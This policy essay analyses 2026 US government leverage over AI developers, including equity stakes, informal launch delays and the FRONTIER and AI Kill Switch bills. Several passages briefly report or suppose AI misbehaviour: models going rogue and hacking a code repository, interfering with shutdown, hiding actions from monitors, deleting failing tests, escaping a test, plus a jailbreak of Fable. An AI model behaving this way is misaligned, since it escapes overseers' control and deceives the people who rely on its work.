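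In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China in exchange for the export licences it needed. The government received no shares or veto. Trump later set the figure at 25% for a more powerful chip. The legal basis is doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

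The Council on Foreign Relations argues that such interventions belong to "a single, evolving pattern" and notes that they have critics in both parties, including senators Rand Paul and Chuck Schumer.

The requests to AI developers most resemble the government's share in U.S. Steel, because in both cases the government can influence particular decisions and receives no money. But U.S. Steel has a list of the decisions the president can veto, and OpenAI had no such list when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

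Nvidia's case is a warning that the government might next ask AI developers for shares or revenue. Lutnick's department controls export licences for AI models as well as chips, and in June he lifted the controls on Anthropic in return for commitments about its conduct. He could have asked for shares or revenue instead, though there is no evidence that he did.

### Who wants public stakes in AI developers?

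Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said this three days after signing the executive order. He was thinking mainly of sharing the money. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him as wanting an arrangement in which the public "essentially becomes a partner".

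OpenAI was interested, and had already proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. At Anthropic's valuation, 5% would be worth about $48 billion. The report appeared on 2 July, while OpenAI was waiting to release GPT-5.6 to the public and had good reason to please officials. But OpenAI had published its wealth fund proposal before officials asked it to limit the launch, so the delay can't have prompted the idea.

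Tech Times wrote that Anthropic was "sitting it out". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for income support.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business first. A seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to his office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.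 Those goals will often conflict, so the commissioners would have to choose between them.

The bill's financial assumptions are optimistic. A 5% annual payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Paying that to everyone would leave almost nothing for the housing, education and health care that Sanders also wants to fund. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the public would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies don't yet make a profit.

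Roll Call gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican Congress of the time, but the campaign group MoveOn started a petition for it (*Tell Congress*). Wilkins and Tucker defend public stakes in major companies for their "civic dividends" (*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, 2026). Ackerman wants a full takeover of AI companies because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026).

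Opponents of nationalisation think the state would be a poor owner. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) points out that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control. Khanna's *Who should own AI?* (2026), a reply to two economists who wanted to nationalise parts of the industry, argues that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player.

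Trump and Sanders want different rights, so they agree on less than it seems. Altman's 5% would give the public money but little control. Sanders told reporters that the public also needs "the ability to stand up and say no". By then the Commerce Department had already said no to Anthropic without owning any shares in it.

### What forecasters expected in 2024

In 2024, AI policy researchers were already predicting "soft nationalisation". They expected the US government to gain control of AI developers through many separate measures as its security worries grew, and to take over a company completely only as a last resort. These measures could include inspections, limits on customers, security rules, board seats and minority stakes.

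Much of this prediction has held up. The government tested models before release, approved customers and restricted foreign access without taking ownership. But the prediction was also that control would increase progressively, and so far it hasn't risen steadily. The government intervened most forcefully in June, lifted its export controls within three weeks, and in September accepted a pledge that left companies to police themselves.

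The term "soft nationalisation" is also so broad that the prediction could hardly be wrong. If inspections and government contracts count, the United States has softly nationalised its airlines and drug companies too. Asking which of an owner's rights the state has acquired is more informative.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The leading developers would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He didn't think this had to be "literal nationalization". The companies might work for the state much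 as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed. He predicted that a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems, could change the mood in Washington, and reports that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems seem to have done so. But the government has not responded as he expected. The developers are still competitors, and the Pentagon pushed Anthropic away instead of drawing it into a national project.

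His main arguments for a state project concern dangers that limits on releases do little to reduce. A foreign spy can steal a model's weights before any customer has used the model. A chief executive could misuse a very powerful model inside the company without releasing it. If officials come to worry more about these dangers than about who buys the finished product, they will want powers over security and research that they didn't use in 2026.

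### Does the state need to own anything?

The government arguably already gets most of what it wants. Its main aims in June were to keep hacking tools from adversaries and give defenders a head start, and influence over who gets a model and when serves both. It got that influence without having to buy a company or compensate shareholders. Investors lose the money if a model fails commercially, and victims will probably sue the developer if a model causes harm.

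Officials are tempted to overuse control without ownership because they lose nothing directly by asking for another week, whereas an owner who delays a product loses sales and so has a reason to keep the delay short. The delay may still harm the country later. Stratfor warned in June that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

A government that can only hold back launches has little say over most of what a developer does. OpenAI and Anthropic still decide whom to hire, what to train, how much to charge and what to do with the profits. They can also use a new model for their own research while the public waits, and this may be where the most capable models matter most. Officials would need far more than a list of approved customers to steer that research.

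The arrangement is therefore a long way from nationalisation, and the number of days understates the government's power only a little. A veto like the one the government holds over U.S. Steel can influence a company even when unused, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic. But his power comes from a contested reading of export law, and it affects Americans only when a developer can't tell them apart from foreigners.

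A special share in an AI developer would remove both limits. It could give the president a lasting veto over launches for both American and foreign customers. If a company agreed to the share in exchange for an export licence, it would cost far less than Sanders's plan. Trump would then have power over releases much closer to an owner's, while investors kept paying for the research.

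## Would a licensing statute be better than informal requests?

Congress could replace the requests with a law that gives officials a defined, limited power over releases. Among people who think the government already licenses AI in practice, some want officials to have a proper legal power, while others want them to drop the review or make it truly optional.

Adam Conner belongs to the first group. He accepts that the government may sometimes stop a release, and the Center for American Progress article says the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate". He thinks Congress may have to give the president "a clear temporary ability to restrict AI models", with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. He warns that without public rules, officials could secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold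 it from the Democrats. The override is probably the weakest of his safeguards, because Congress can generally reverse an executive decision only by passing a new law, which the president can veto.

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any government power to approve AI releases. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. Officials might start by asking for safeguards against hacking, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. He cites China, where a filing requirement turned into an approval requirement.

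In May, before the executive order, Loesel argued that "the Administration does not need coercive authority to accomplish its goals". He favoured a proposal by the former Trump adviser Dean Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. Developers would agree to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Officials could then look for threats and prepare a response, but the developer would still decide when to launch.

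The proposal is attractive and resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing since 2024, but calling a review voluntary would leave the Commerce Secretary's export controls in place. Secretary Howard Lutnick forced Fable 5 offline even though the government had reportedly tested it before its launch. To make review strictly optional, Congress would probably have to restrict those controls or, as Japan did in 1993, forbid officials to penalise a refusal. So opponents of licensing may need a statute too, though a very different one from Conner's.

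*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) takes a middle position. It would keep the executive order's scheme but stop the NSA from both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluations, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't depend on developers for money, but many do depend on the Pentagon, which would choose the assessors and has been in a dispute with Anthropic for most of 2026. The plan would make the review more credible but wouldn't settle whether a developer can refuse it.

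### The case for staying informal

The White House denies that it licenses AI, and in mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Even so, there is a good case for handling some of these problems by request.

One advantage of informal requests is speed. An official can phone a developer on the day a danger appears, whereas a new law takes months to pass and longer to put into practice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main bill on the subject, officials would have 180 days to write most of the rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety plans. OpenAI might release several more models in that time. But once in effect, the law would let officials act within hours.

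Some secrecy is also necessary. If officials discover that a model can break into hospital computers, they can't safely publish the details until the hospitals have fixed the flaw. But that doesn't justify hiding the procedure officials follow. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to publish its final orders, but would allow it to black out passages to protect national security and give those passages to Congress in a classified annex.

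Flexibility is a stronger argument for informal requests. Nobody has a settled test for whether a model is too dangerous to release, and Congress could easily write a bad one into law. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of computing power. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it. With informal requests, officials could ask the developers to limit release without waiting for Congress.

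Defenders can also point out that the known waits for a general release lasted only 13 days, and that Sam Altman welcomed government testing if the process was understandable, fair and quick. In July it was at least fairly quick. But a process with secret rules is hard to call understandable, and a company planning its next launch can't assume the wait will be 13 days again.

### What the developers want

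On the night it took Fable, its best product, offline, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked Congress for a milder rule, under which developers of powerful models would disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

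OpenAI also says it wants federal rules. In September, Altman welcomed the idea of a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Such a framework need not include a power to stop a launch, so the two companies could be asking for quite different laws.

Critics suspect that large developers ask for regulation because they can afford it and smaller rivals can't. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes this as a central belief of Leading the Future, a campaign network that opposes strict AI rules. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave the network $25 million, so a leader of one of the largest developers is helping to fund the argument that regulation protects large developers. He may believe that argument. The network also wants a single federal law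 to override the states' rules, which would suit large developers.

Incumbents can also gain from informal requests, since officials invited the largest companies to see the Framework while smaller ones had to guess what it said. A statute can at least exempt small firms openly. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A start-up would fall far below both figures. But because a developer has to meet both conditions, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would avoid the outside assessments, unless it belonged to a company with enough revenue.

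### Requests and antitrust law

A developer sued by its customers for delaying a launch has a good defense if a statute required the delay, but may not if it agreed to a government request. Steelmakers discovered this problem in the 1970s, before Congress gave them immunity, and the AI companies encountered a limited form of it in September.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development and strengthening safety measures. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California and asked to represent other subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, they argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition are giving customers less for their money.

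Amodei had seen the danger and suggested in the essay that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption", a statement that probably helps the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs must still prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same idea on the same day is not enough by itself.

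According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say they have no objection to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation. They object to rivals settling the matter among themselves. Although the lawsuit is not about a government request, such a request could lead companies to do this.

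Suppose officials invite four developers to a meeting and ask them all to hold back their next models until January. If each developer then decides separately, there may be no agreement between competitors. If they discuss the request at the meeting and promise to wait together, their subscribers could bring much the same lawsuit. The companies would want to argue that the government made them wait, but the plaintiffs could quote the White House, which insists that these decisions belong to the companies.

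OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 carried little of this risk because no competitor had to join in. The risk is greater when companies work together, for instance on the common testing standard that Anthropic promised to help develop. A statute could reduce the risk by placing a separate duty on each company.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give officials a clear power to stop a model. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte, a California Republican, said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced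 AI* (2026).

Under this bill, developers would not normally need approval to launch a model, but they would have to publish a report on its risks by launch day. Large developers would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.

The bill would license assessors rather than developers. Very large developers would need an assessment from an independent organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That standard is very vague, but it would be public. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

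The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The procedure has several stages:

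1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Normally the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why there isn't time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show the developer the information behind the order.
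3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.
4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and is renewable, but each renewal needs new findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order before a federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days.

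Every order would have to include the conditions for ending it. The Secretary would also have to answer within 14 days if a developer asked for the order to be lifted, a right Anthropic did not have in June.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction that bypassed the procedure. This clause would provide much of the bill's value to developers, because it limits the powers officials could use to back up a request.

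### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is shorter and addresses a different danger. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked a major repository of computer code. Lieu wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

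Developers above a revenue threshold would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, but only after determining that an incident has occurred. Incidents include interfering with a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitoring system, and unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

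The definition also covers any case where a system pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. AI systems also do this in trivial ways, such as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Any response must be proportionate, but the Secretary would still have wide discretion over when to act.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, lawyers could argue over whether the break-in was still part of the test. The bill should be clearer about this, since developers test their newest models before anyone else uses them.

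The table compares the two powers with the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic.

| | Letter to Anthropic | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two others |
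| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | None |
| Appeal to officials | Talks, with no deadline | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours; decision within five days, and silence means no |
| Court review | Very narrow | Full review, but only of a final order | D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |
| Maximum civil fine | About $300,000 per violation, or twice the transaction's value | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

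### Would the bills have changed anything in June?

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to Anthropic or OpenAI in June. Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable, but nobody had reported that Fable had caused an incident. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had not yet launched.

The FRONTIER Act would have made a difference to Anthropic, though perhaps less than its sponsors hope. Lutnick would have had to explain how a jailbreak that turned up minor, known flaws could contribute to a billion dollars of damage. He might have struggled, especially as other models could find the same flaws. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". But its exception for publicly accessible information doesn't apply to information available only from another AI model, so it is unclear whether pointing to rival models would have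 helped Anthropic.

The bill's deadlines would not have brought Fable back sooner either. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, and Fable returned on 1 July. The bill allows only constitutional challenges until there is a final order, so the entire 19-day shutdown could have happened without a judge considering whether the risk was real.

The earlier calculation about OpenAI's choice assumed a 13-day wait and three times as much harm from each day of shutdown as from each day of waiting. On those assumptions, complying does less expected harm than refusing if the chance of a 30-day shutdown is above 14%. For a 45-day shutdown, the threshold falls to about 10%. The bill would therefore make refusing safer only if it made officials less likely to act. It probably would, since they would need written reasons and would have to tell Congress within three days.

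OpenAI could also have responded more confidently to the request to limit GPT-5.6. Neither bill forbids officials from asking for a delay, but under the FRONTIER Act Lutnick would have had fewer ways to punish a refusal. OpenAI's own tests found that its strongest model could not build a complete, working attack by itself, so an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have been hard to establish.

He might still have avoided the bill's exclusive procedure, because it covers only restrictions based on that kind of risk. He could have cited export control law and the danger of foreign spies using the model, roughly as he did with Anthropic. Congress could prevent this by applying the procedure to any order that keeps a frontier model from the public, whatever the stated reason.

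The bill would also give officials more power in some respects. An emergency order could cover American users as well as foreign ones, and could stop a company from using its own model internally. It could limit access to particular people, so officials could require a limited release instead of asking for one. The Commerce Secretary alone would make the decision. He would have to consult the new Under Secretary, whom he appoints, but could ignore the advice.

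A temporary emergency power of this kind would still improve on the June letter. It would require a reason and an end date, and it would eventually give the developer a court hearing. Full licensing, with approval required before every major launch, is harder to justify while officials and developers can't agree on what counts as a dangerous result. A good law would probably let judges review a provisional order within days. Congress could also require officials to put requests in writing, which would take them very little effort.

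### Prospects after the elections

Neither bill got far in 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterm elections, though a few senators were still trying.

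Democrats then won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, including "mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models", to pass in the first few months of 2027. Requiring approval before release would make it a real licence. Hashim was writing the morning after the election, when it looked as if Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end a Senate debate.

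Getting Trump's signature is a bigger obstacle. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even on Hashim's highest figures, Democrats would need 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, because the defeat could cost his advisers their influence and AI companies are toning down their opposition to regulation. Trump could also justify signing by citing the White House Accord, which left room for putting its safety measures into law. But a bill like the FRONTIER Act would take away some of the freedom his officials had in June, and he has shown no sign of wanting to give that up.

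Democrats can do some things without him. Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the action against Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6. Committees could ask Lutnick under oath what he told Altman in June and subpoena the seven-page Framework.
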